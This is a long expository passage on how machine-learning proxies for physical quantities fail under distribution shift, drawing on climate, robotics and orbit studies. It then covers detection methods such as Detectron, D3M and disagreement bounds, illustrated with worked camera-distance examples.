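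The rewritten inputs were much less reliable when the change was from ocean to continents. They barely reduced the error for the warm planet, and a simple linear regression did better in both climates. A network trained on the cold planet with continents and tested on the cold ocean planet did worse with the rewritten inputs than with the original ones (312 versus 247). Beucler and colleagues chose these inputs to withstand warming, and they note that rescaling evaporation works less well over land.

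General-purpose methods for improving generalisation showed nearly the opposite pattern. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, and batch normalisation rescales its internal signals. Adding both to the original network cut its error on the cold planet with continents from 1,098 to 258, but raised its error in the warmer climate from 2,167 to 3,225. Combining them with the rewritten inputs gave low errors in both tests, 224 and 483.

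Choosing new inputs requires some trial and error. In early experiments, rewriting temperature alone seemed to make generalisation worse, and it helped only after humidity had been rewritten too. Beucler and colleagues ranked the candidates by how well networks generalised from the cold climate to one 4 degrees warmer, then tested the chosen inputs at 8 degrees warmer. The method doesn't require training data from the final climate, but researchers still need some way to check that the physical reasoning was right.

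*CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) trains a network to convert the temperature and humidity at each height into three new inputs, from which it must be able to reconstruct the originals. Training pushes two of these inputs to have the same distributions in the present climate and in one 4 degrees warmer, and only those two are used for the estimate. The third can carry information that differs between the climates. Training requires temperature and humidity data from the warmer climate, but not the correct answers for it.

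Their score is R², the share of the variation that the estimates explain, averaged over five outputs.

| Inputs | Present climate | 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The learned inputs gave the best results on average, but their results varied more between training runs than those from relative humidity and buoyancy. When Liu and O'Gorman estimated outputs more like those of Beucler and colleagues, the two kinds of input did about equally well in the warm climate. The learned inputs also reproduced the increase in the heaviest rainfall, whereas relative humidity and buoyancy led to too little rain at almost every intensity.

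Matching distributions can hide real changes, a risk that physical reasoning avoids. If a building becomes 5 degrees warmer, forcing its thermometer readings to have the same distribution as before would hide the warming. In the extreme case, the network could turn every input into the same number, which would match the distributions perfectly but contain no information. Liu and O'Gorman prevent this by keeping the matching weak enough that the numbers still vary.

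Both studies took their correct answers from simulations and tested the networks outside the climate models they are meant to join. *Navigating the Noise* (2023) suggests that stable inputs may matter even without warming once a network runs inside a climate model, because the network's errors could push the simulated air into conditions absent from its training data.

### Varying the training conditions

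If engineers don't know how to rewrite an input, they can try to make a shortcut unreliable during training. Domain randomisation does this by randomly varying a simulator's settings. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the aim as maximising average performance over a chosen distribution of settings. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) explains that these settings can be visual, such as lighting and textures, or physical, such as mass and friction.

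Randomisation weakens a shortcut only if it varies the factor that makes the shortcut work. For example, random colours, weather and lighting do not change how a car's position in the image relates to its distance, however many images the simulator produces. Varying the camera's height breaks this relation, because the same position then corresponds to different distances.

The amount of variation matters as much as the choice of factor. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a robot for kitchen tasks, varies the camera's position with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres and its angle by up to 5 degrees. That may be enough to cover small errors in mounting a robot's camera. For the earlier example of a road camera mounted 1.5 metres high, a 3-centimetre change in height would change the distance corresponding to a given image position by only 2%, so image position would remain an excellent cue to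 distance.

Suppose a model estimates distance from both position and apparent size, and differences between cars cause errors of about 10% in the distance estimate based on size. The best weights on the two estimates are inversely proportional to the variances of their percentage errors. The calculation below averages the logarithms of the distances because the errors are proportional. The table shows the effect of then raising the camera by 0.76 metres when a car of average width is 20 metres away.

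| Standard deviation of camera height in training | Weight on position | Typical error near the old height | Estimate from the higher camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 96% | 2% | 13.5 m |
| 45 cm | 10% | 9% | 19.2 m |

With the narrow range, the estimate is almost as bad as one based on position alone. The wide range nearly removes the error caused by the higher camera, but more than quadruples the typical error near the old height. *Phys2Real* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in robotics, where controllers trained with randomisation often learn averaged behaviour that is more robust but performs worse.

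Engineers must therefore predict both which factors will change and by how much. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varies the background, irrelevant objects on the table, the camera's position, the lighting and the table's height. For the camera, it varies only position, so it does not cover a tilted camera or a new lens. *Physical AI* describes an automatic version that widens each range once the model performs well enough within the current one. This helps set the ranges, but engineers still have to choose the factors.

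These robotics studies tested how well robots were controlled rather than how accurately quantities were measured, so they give only indirect evidence about errors in metres or degrees. Ling and colleagues' drone network estimated distances from a wide range of camera heights, but it was tested only at heights within its training range. Beucler and colleagues provide a more useful comparison for a physical quantity, although they combined two climates instead of randomising a simulator. When they trained networks on both the cold and the warm ocean planets, those with rewritten inputs still had lower errors than those with the original inputs in about 95% of cases, so the physical knowledge remained useful even with wider training data.

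Training under varied conditions also helps when the model receives the changing factor as an input. *Phys2Real* trains controllers that take an object's physical properties as inputs and adapt to new estimates of them during use. For a road camera, the corresponding input would be its height. This input did not help Kumar and colleagues' detector, but all its training images came from one height. With images from many heights, a network could learn how height changes the meaning of an image position and keep using position as a cue instead of giving it a low weight.

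## What can tests before use show?

Engineers usually test a proxy on held-out data. A low average error there is good evidence that the error will stay low on new data of the same kind, but it doesn't show which cues the model uses or whether they would work in another environment. For example, an ordinary network did almost as well as Koledić and colleagues' weighted network on held-out KITTI images, but far worse on Argoverse images.

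### Models that score alike and differ elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out error. A model that would keep working may be among them, but the held-out test gives no reason to prefer it. This differs from the case of cue B in the two-cue example, where every model with the lowest possible error had to use the cue that later failed.

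An epidemic is a simple example. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate at which one infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 per day if β is 0.8 and D is 2, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard model of epidemics, about 8% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 40% with the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, forecasts that fitted the same early data had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast that training produced depended on the initial value of D.

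D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that estimate the pressure inside a person's eye, partly from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a group in place of the others, and each of the 1,000 models used a different selection. The models had similar errors on held-out people from the mainly British training population, but their errors varied far more on people from outside it. The rank correlation between errors on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on the training population would have been little better for the other group than choosing one at random.

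Neural networks trained on the same data can score almost identically on ordinary tests but differ more when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. All fifty networks did much worse on the pixelated images, but some lost more accuracy than others, and their scores on ordinary images did not predict which.

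A change of instrument had the same effect on ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. The networks differed only in the random start of their final training stage, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new type of camera, but a statistical test by D'Amour and colleagues suggests that the small sample does not easily explain the difference.

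They recommend stress tests, which check a specific behaviour that the application requires. Engineers can split the results by group, as Martin and colleagues did with skin tone, or collect data under a known change, such as a new camera height. They can also compare pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, like the road images with pasted cars. Running these tests on several retrained copies shows which behaviours vary between copies because the training data do not determine them.

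### Predicting and measuring

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that underspecification matters more when people treat a model's output as a measurement. A good predictor only has to come close to the known answers, but accepted measuring instruments should also be interchangeable. For example, people expect a liquid thermometer and an electrical resistance thermometer to give the same temperature, even though they work differently. If two thermometers disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, physicists treat that as a fault rather than noise.

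Žliobaitė calls the required agreement measurement stability. The measurement of a quantity z is stable if

$$m_1(\phi_1(o),c)\approx m_2(\phi_2(o),c)\quad\text{for all } m_1,m_2\in M_z,\; o\in O,\; c\in C_z$$

M_z is the set of models that the same training and validation procedure would accept, and m₁ and m₂ are any two of them. O is the set of possible observations. One observation o could be everything a box of sensors records in an hour, and φ₁(o) and φ₂(o) are the inputs that m₁ and m₂ take from it. C_z is the set of contexts c, such as places and periods, in which z keeps its meaning. The sign ≈ means equal apart from permitted changes of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any two accepted models should therefore give the same value for the same observation in every context in C_z. A robustness test, by contrast, keeps one model and changes its inputs or environment.

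To show that ordinary tests can miss instability, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to estimate air temperature from a public gas-sensor dataset. Model A used sensors intended for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B used sensors intended for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Both also used absolute and relative humidity. Žliobaitė fitted them to the first 60% of the record, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%.

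The models had similar mean squared errors, at most about 2, or a typical error of about 1.4 degrees. They were also similarly calibrated, meaning the true temperature fell within each model's error margins about equally often. When Žliobaitė added random noise to the inputs, the models' errors grew at similar rates. But the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature, staying between roughly −0.3 and +0.4 degrees.

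This is a real but weak example of the pattern. It comes from one data set and two models, and the disagreement is small compared with either model's errors. A few tenths of a degree would not matter for many uses, and the definition doesn't specify how close two values must be. Žliobaitė links the disagreement to the passage of time but calculated it only for the later period, so the case doesn't show that the disagreement was smaller during training.

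The case also shows why agreement between the models would not prove that they are accurate. If they typically err by about a degree and never differ by more than 0.4, they must be making mostly the same errors, probably because they share the humidity inputs. Absolute and relative humidity together nearly determine the temperature, because the saturation point depends on temperature. If the humidity sensor drifted, both estimates would probably shift together, and comparing them would do little to reveal the drift.

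Distance estimates can fail in the same way. If several models used only vertical position, raising the camera would shorten all their estimates by the same amount, and they would still agree. Disagreement is more informative, because if two models differ by 4 metres, at least one must be wrong by at least 2 metres.

### Orbits without forces

A model may also predict one quantity almost perfectly without having learned the quantities that explain it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their past ones. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

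Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force on a planet is proportional to its mass and the sun's mass and falls with the square of the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network to estimate this force, giving it the true value for 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system. Its estimates for the other points were poor.

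In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best matched its estimates. They repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three of the five did not include distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

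Some of the failure may come from missing information. A heavy planet and a light one at the same distance from the same sun follow practically the same orbit, so the network could learn little about a planet's mass from its positions, while the comparison model was given the masses directly. But missing masses alone would not explain why the formulas left out distance. The test is good evidence that predicting positions accurately did not make this network good at estimating force. It does not show that its position predictions were unreliable, or that every network trained on orbits would fail in the same way.

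*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear readout of these codes recovered only 86% of the variation in the coordinates.

Liu and colleagues trained networks on unbinned coordinates from a simpler simulation of one planet and a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). This reversal suggests that the two networks worked differently,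 although Zou and Marttinen's probes showed that information a probe can recover need not determine a model's answers.

The network that received 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so an engineer choosing by held-out error would pick it. It seems to predict by continuing an ellipse, which works as long as a single sun dominates the planet's motion. If another star passed close by, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, although the law of gravitation would still hold. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to predict better under such changes, but they did not test this.

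### Better at home, better abroad?

Engineers with data from a second environment can use it to test a model before deployment. When researchers compare many models this way, the ones that are more accurate in the training environment are usually more accurate in the new one too. Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Many researchers take it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, because relying on one should raise a model's accuracy in the training environment and lower it in the new one.

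*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with this pattern leave out the shifts that would make spurious correlations harmful. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that benchmarks may include harmful shifts but hide them by averaging. Suppose that 80% of the cars in a new city are on level roads and 20% are on slopes. One model has a mean error of 3 metres on level roads and 6 on slopes, or 3.6 overall. Another, which was more accurate in the training city, has errors of 2 and 8 metres, or 3.2 overall. The second model's lower overall error hides its larger error on slopes.

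Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method to search for such groups without knowing what defines them. For each benchmark, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which examples from the new environment each model classified correctly. The method gives every example a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to make the correlation between the models' accuracy in the training environment and their accuracy on the selected examples as negative as possible, while keeping the selection close to a chosen size. The table gives the largest selections with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

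| Task | Examples from the new environment | Largest selection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments: toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from one hospital: tumour or not | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital: tumour or not | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
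| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over the selected 55,000.

A search through so many examples could easily find a negative correlation by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models for the search and calculated the final correlations from other models. They also tried different types of network for the search and the final test. In the X-ray example they report, this changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion. Random selections of examples kept the positive correlation. The correlation was close to zero for the examples that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlation.

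These checks show that the pattern applies to new models, but not whether a new batch of X-rays would contain a similar group, because the final correlations use the same images as the search. Mislabelled images could also produce a negative correlation, since a better model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. The comparison with the most misclassified images makes this less likely as a general explanation, but it can't rule out label errors on images where the models disagreed.

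Better models can do worse on a selection overall and still do better on most of the images in it. Suppose the model that is more accurate in the training environment is 10 percentage points less accurate than another model on 1,000 new images and 2 points more accurate on 4,000 others. Over all 5,000, it is 0.4 points less accurate. A search for the largest possible selection tends to include many images on which the better models do better, so the 77% figure doesn't mean that they do worse on three quarters of the X-rays.

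The results show that a rising average can hide a decline for some cases, but they don't show how common harmful shortcuts are. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference abstract that the positive pattern "can be" a product of averaging, which is more cautious than another version, where they write that it "often" is. A stronger test would define a group by some recorded property, such as the slope of the road, and check that group on fresh data. Among the benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues could examine such properties only for the X-rays, where one class of lung-lining conditions was somewhat more common in the selection than in the full set (68% against 61%).

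### Changing one cue at a time

A cue-conflict test measures cue reliance directly. For a continuous quantity, the engineer changes one cue in steps, keeps the others fixed and records how far the estimate moves. If Z_p is the distance that a car's position in the image implies and Ẑ is the model's estimate, the reliance on position is the slope

$$w_p = \frac{\Delta \hat Z}{\Delta Z_p}$$

With the 1.5-metre camera from the earlier example, the tyres of a car at 20 metres are 54 pixels below the horizon, and those of a car at 25 metres are 43.2 pixels below it. Moving the car up by 10.8 pixels without resizing it therefore changes only the distance that position implies. Shrinking the car to 80% of its size while keeping its tyres on the same row changes only the distance that size implies. An invented model might respond like this:

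| Distance implied by position | Distance implied by size | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 25 m | 20 m | 24 m |
| 20 m | 25 m | 21 m |
| 25 m | 25 m | 25 m |

The slope is 4/5 = 0.8 for position and 1/5 = 0.2 for size. The last row, where both cues change by 5 metres, is a check for other influences on the estimate. If the estimate had risen by only 3 metres there, the model would also be relying on something the edit didn't change, or pulling its estimates towards a typical distance.

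The slopes can be used to predict an error before it happens. If this camera is raised by 0.76 metres, the position in the image of a car 20 metres away implies a distance that is 6.7 metres too short, so with a slope of 0.8 the estimate should fall by about 5 metres. MonoDepth, which followed position and ignored size, would have a slope close to 1 for position and close to 0 for size. In the tests on vision-language models, the models judged only which of two objects was closer, so reliance could be measured only as a loss of accuracy.

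One step is not enough to establish a slope, because a model's estimate may track a cue through small conflicts but stop tracking it when the picture becomes implausible. The steps should cover the changes engineers expect in use, at several starting distances and in many scenes. Editing can also leave traces that affect the estimate. Cutting out a car and pasting it back in the same place checks for this, since the estimate should not change.

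The edit must also leave the valid evidence intact. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, discuss this for systems that detect synthetic speech. In one common data set, real and synthetic recordings differ in how much silence they contain, so a detector can use silence as a shortcut. Removing a band of frequencies is an ambiguous test, because the edit might lower performance only by removing real traces of synthesis. Rubio and colleagues think it is cleaner to add silence or noise before or after the speech. In one of their detectors, adding 4 seconds of either to the synthetic recordings increased a measure of costly errors more than fortyfold.

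Even that edit needs checking. Rubio and colleagues adjust every recording to about 4 seconds. If they did this after adding 4 seconds at the start, almost no speech would remain, and even a detector without any shortcut would fail.

A slope of 0.8 for position does no harm as long as the camera stays where it is, so a high slope is not a fault in itself. For a watermark or a camera's identity, however, the slope should usually be zero.

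Some cues are hard to edit without changing the rest of the input, such as total fat in a milk spectrum. Engineers can instead keep the cue fixed and vary the quantity being estimated, by choosing milk samples with the same total fat but different amounts of one fatty acid. A model that measures the acid should give estimates that rise and fall with the true amount across these samples, while a model that only converts total fat into a typical amount of the acid will give the same estimate for all of them.

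## How can one tell without new measurements that a proxy has stopped tracking?

Suppose someone builds a half-scale model of a street, parks a half-size car on it, and photographs it from half the distance with the camera at half its usual height. The picture is identical to one of the real street. With the camera from the earlier examples, the tyres of a real car 20 metres away appear 54 pixels below the horizon. By the position formula, the tyres of the half-size car, 10 metres from a camera 0.75 metres up, also appear 720 × 0.75/10 = 54 pixels below the horizon. The cars are equally wide in the two pictures. Any calculation that uses only the picture must therefore give the same result for both, including any calculation meant to warn of a wrong distance.

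The same limit applies to whole data sets. If the ageing ozone sensor's response falls from 2 millivolts per part per billion to 1.5 while the ozone in the air rises by a third, the distribution of signals stays exactly the same. Every estimate is then 25% too low, and no test on the signals alone can detect the error.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for classifiers. Suppose we know everything about the old data, including the true answers, and the exact distribution of the new inputs. Without assumptions about the classifier, we can work out its accuracy on the new data only if what we know leaves a single possible P(Y | X) for that data. Either of two common assumptions ensures this, but we have to know which one holds. One is a pure input shift, with the new inputs within the range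 of the old ones. The other is a pure label shift, in which only the mix of true values changes.

In an invented example, cars are 30 or 40 metres away, and a proxy estimates 30 metres for any car in the lower row of the image and 40 for any car in the higher row. The training data have 200 cars at each distance, and 180 of those at 30 metres and 60 of those at 40 metres appear in the lower row. The proxy is therefore wrong by 10 metres for 80 of the 400 cars, a mean absolute error of 2 metres. In use, 312 of 400 cars appear in the lower row, compared with 240 in training.

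| What stayed fixed | Cars with a wrong estimate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of distances within each row (input shift) | 89 | 2.2 m |
| How the cars at each distance spread over the rows (label shift) | 56 | 1.4 m |

The same pictures are compatible with a proxy that has become slightly worse and with one that has become clearly better. If the camera may also have moved, the error could be much larger than either figure. Collecting more pictures doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that more inputs without answers describe the inputs more precisely but can't reveal which of the compatible relations produced them.

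All the warning methods below therefore rely on an assumption about the shift or on information from outside the model's input.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest monitors test whether the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on image data. The best approach used an already trained classifier to reduce each image to a few numbers, then applied a standard statistical test to them.

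One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the old cars and 55% of the new ones have their tyres more than 60 pixels below the horizon, the gap at that point is 25 percentage points. With a very large old sample and a 5% false-alarm rate, a gap of about 14 points triggers an alarm when there are 100 new cars, but about 1.4 points is enough when there are 10,000. More data therefore lets the monitor detect smaller differences, whether or not they affect the estimates. For example, a sensitive enough test on colour would raise an alarm over a slightly different mix of car colours, even if the proxy does not use colour.

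Harmful changes can go undetected for the reason given above, as with the ozone sensor. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors using no true answers assume that the inputs and their relation to the answer often change together. This is often true for a camera. Raising it by 0.76 metres moves every car down the image, so a test on image position would set off an alarm. The same test would also set off an alarm if the camera stayed put and every car came a third closer, because the image positions would be exactly the same as with the raised camera. The proxy would still be correct in that case.

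### Training a second model to disagree

A more selective method tests whether the old data determine the answers for the new inputs. Disagreement methods do this by deliberately searching for equally good models that differ on those inputs, whereas the models compared in the previous section happened to differ after retraining.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call their version the Detectron. It takes a batch of new inputs without answers and works as follows:

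1. Train a second classifier to give the right answers on the old training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on the new batch. Agreement on the old data has priority, because contradicting the deployed classifier on the entire batch earns less than one extra correct answer on the old data.
2. Set aside the new inputs on which the two differ, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Stop after at most five classifiers.
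3. Record the share of the batch on which any of these classifiers differs from the deployed one.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of unseen old data, and sound the alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of them.

Step 4 is necessary because a flexible classifier can be made to disagree about some inputs even when nothing has changed. The test therefore depends on how much easier it is to produce disagreement on the new batch than on unchanged data.

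Retraining classifiers for each batch is slow and requires keeping the training data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called D3M that avoids both problems. The model learns a probability distribution over its last layer's outputs instead of a single set of outputs. D3M draws many samples from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any sample disagrees with the model's average prediction. The table gives the share of batches in which each method detected a shift known to lower accuracy.

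| Shift | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object photographs from a later collection | 37% | 83% | 40% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% | 96% | 89% | 99% |
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 24% | 82% | 38% | 69% |

These rates are high for such small batches, but the comparison with Detectron gives D3M an advantage. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues allowed D3M false alarms on 10% of unshifted batches, while the Detectron figures match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported with only 5% allowed. D3M's results also varied greatly between runs. The 69% figure for the heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

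Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on pre-2018 data and monitored it in half-year periods afterwards. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in other age groups, its performance clearly fell, and D3M and all the other methods they tried detected the change.

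### What the amount of disagreement bounds

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) turn disagreement into an upper limit on the error. They define the disagreement discrepancy Δ(h, h′) of two classifiers as how often they disagree on the new data minus how often they disagree on the old data. A classifier h is wrong exactly when it disagrees with the true answers, so its error on the new data equals its error on the old data plus its discrepancy with the true answers. Nobody knows that discrepancy. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic h′, a second classifier that agrees with h as much as possible on the old data and as little as possible on the new data. They assume that the critic's discrepancy with h is at least as large as that of the true answers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

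$$\text{error}_{new}(h)\;\le\;\text{error}_{old}(h)+\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_{old}+4n_{new})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{old}\,n_{new}}}$$

where the first two terms on the right come from samples of n_old old and n_new new inputs, and the last term allows for chance in the sampling.

Suppose h is wrong on 8% of the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old data and 17% of the new, a discrepancy of 15 percentage points. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, the last term adds 2.7 points, so the error on the new data is at most about 26%. If the discrepancy is small for every critic, the limit stays close to 8%.

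In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on image data, the limit almost always held, even where accuracy had fallen by as much as 70%. But it depends on finding a good critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a poorly trained critic makes the limit too low, so the true error may exceed it.

A relation shift can break the assumption completely. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, any critic disagrees with h equally often on both, apart from chance, so the discrepancy is about zero. The limit then stays close to the old error even if the correct answer for every input has changed, which means the ozone sensor would pass this test too.

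### How often do alarms match real harm?

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) made the widest recent comparison in *When to Trust a PFN*. They tested 15 existing detectors and a new one, CALD, on 14 shifts, using classifiers for tabular data that take the training examples as part of their input. Seven of the shifts lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which they counted as harmful.

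CALD briefly adjusts the classifier's final layers to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a set of old examples. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the classifier can't do both, and its error on the old examples stays high. An unusually low error therefore suggests that the new cases differ, and it triggers the alarm. The table gives alarm rates averaged over the seven shifts of each kind, with every detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted data.

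| Detector | What it monitors | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | how far new inputs lie from the training data | 64% | 87% |
| D-MMD | the difference between the old and new input distributions | 94% | 83% |
| Maximum probability | the classifier's confidence in its answers | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth | the gradients that new inputs produce in the network | 76% | 36% |
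| CALD on the classifier TabPFN | forced disagreement | 77% | 53% |
| CALD on the classifier TabICL | forced disagreement | 95% | 43% |

A detector's 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted data is weak evidence of how often it will raise false alarms after a harmless change. In one of the income-prediction tasks, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 older detectors raised an alarm almost every time. One of those 12, Mahalanobis distance, detected only 18% of the batches in a bird-recognition task where accuracy fell by 11.6 points.

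CALD on TabICL has the best combination in the table, though its lead over watching the classifier's confidence is modest. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tuned CALD's learning rate for each task using data from the known shift, which wouldn't be available in real monitoring, but they found similar average performance with a fixed rate. They exclude relation shifts from the method's scope.

All these detectors monitor classifiers. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest extending theirs to numerical estimates by training the second model to differ from the first as much as possible in squared error, but leave this to future work. One difficulty is that distance estimates, unlike class labels, can differ by any amount, so the second model could produce a huge disagreement by changing a few estimates wildly.

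### Comparing two proxies for the same distance

Engineers who know the physics can build the second model themselves and choose what it depends on. For a car 20 metres away, raising the camera by 0.76 metres reduces the distance estimated from the car's position in the image to 13.3 metres, while the distance estimated from its size stays at 20 metres, so comparing the two estimates reveals the fault.

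A single car is enough to reveal a change that large. If differences between cars typically cause errors of about 10% in the size estimate, the errors are about 2 metres at this distance, well below the 6.7-metre gap between the size and position estimates. Raising the camera by 3 centimetres shortens the position estimate by 0.4 metres, which is too little to detect from one car. Averaging over 400 cars at that distance reduces the scatter to about 0.1 metres, which makes the gap detectable as long as the average width of the cars has not changed.

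The gap between the proxies doesn't show which one is wrong. If the camera had stayed in place and the cars had become a third narrower, the position proxy would give 20 metres and the size proxy 30, which is nearly the same ratio. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an abstract example with two features, where no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data shows which feature to use. Background knowledge helps here, since cars seldom become a third narrower. The pattern across distances can also help, since a change in camera height changes every position estimate by the same factor and a tilt does not.

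If the focal length doubles instead, both proxies give 10 metres, half the true distance, because both formulas use the old focal length. Adding more proxies from the same camera wouldn't help if they all used it too. In the half-scale street, the two proxies also agree on the wrong distance, 20 metres instead of 10.

Agreement between proxies is therefore evidence only against faults that would affect them differently. Engineers can list the fixed values that each proxy depends on, such as camera height, focal length and typical car width, and look for any that appear in every list. The two temperature models that shared a humidity sensor had a similar common weakness, as do two pulse oximeters of the same design on the same finger. Checking a value that appears in every list requires something other than another proxy of the same kind.

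### Checking estimates against speed and time

A moving car allows such a check. If it drives towards a parked car at 10 metres per second, the distance between them must shrink by 5 metres in half a second. A speedometer and a clock give the expected change without anyone measuring the distance.

| Change | True distance | Position estimate | Size estimate | Drop in the two estimates after driving 5 m |
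|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m | 5 m and 5 m |
| Camera 0.76 m higher | 20 m | 13.3 m | 20 m | 3.3 m and 5 m |
| Cars a third narrower | 20 m | 20 m | 30 m | 5 m and 7.5 m |
| Focal length doubled | 20 m | 10 m | 10 m | 2.5 m and 2.5 m |
| Half-scale street | 10 m | 20 m | 20 m | 10 m and 10 m |

The check detects the doubled focal length and even the half-scale street, because speed provides a length that does not come from the image. If only one proxy is wrong, the check also shows which one.

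Checking changes in the camera's distances against the speedometer also misses some errors. If software measures distance from the camera when it should measure from the front bumper 2 metres ahead, every distance is 2 metres too long, but the changes in distance are still correct. The check also requires an object whose own speed is known, so it works with parked cars and road signs but not with a car in moving traffic. And if engineers had calibrated the speedometer using the camera's distances, both measurements would share the same error and the check wouldn't detect it.

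A faulty proxy can also satisfy a physical law automatically. For example, the fatty acids in milk must add up to the total fat. A model that multiplies total fat by each acid's old share always passes this check, because the old shares add up to 100% whatever the cow has eaten. A useful check has to involve something the proxy did not already use.

### Does the model's own uncertainty rise?

Many models report an uncertainty with each estimate, but it may not rise when the proxy fails. A network that learns its uncertainty from the training data is estimating how large the errors usually were for similar inputs. If new inputs still resemble the training inputs, there is no reason to expect the reported uncertainty to rise.

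The proxy's stated uncertainty can even fall as its true error grows. Suppose the position proxy's only error in training comes from locating the tyres one pixel off. At 20 metres, one pixel corresponds to about 0.37 metres. If the camera is raised by 0.76 metres, the proxy places the same car at 13.3 metres, where one pixel corresponds to 0.16 metres. The stated uncertainty drops by more than half, while the true error grows to 6.7 metres.

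Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and measure the spread of their estimates. This works better if the models rely on different cues. Suppose three models put weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on position and the rest on size. Before the camera moves, all three estimate 20 metres. Afterwards, they estimate 15.3, 14.6 and 13.9 metres. The spread has increased from zero to 1.4 metres, which might trigger an alarm but would be a poor estimate of the size of the error.

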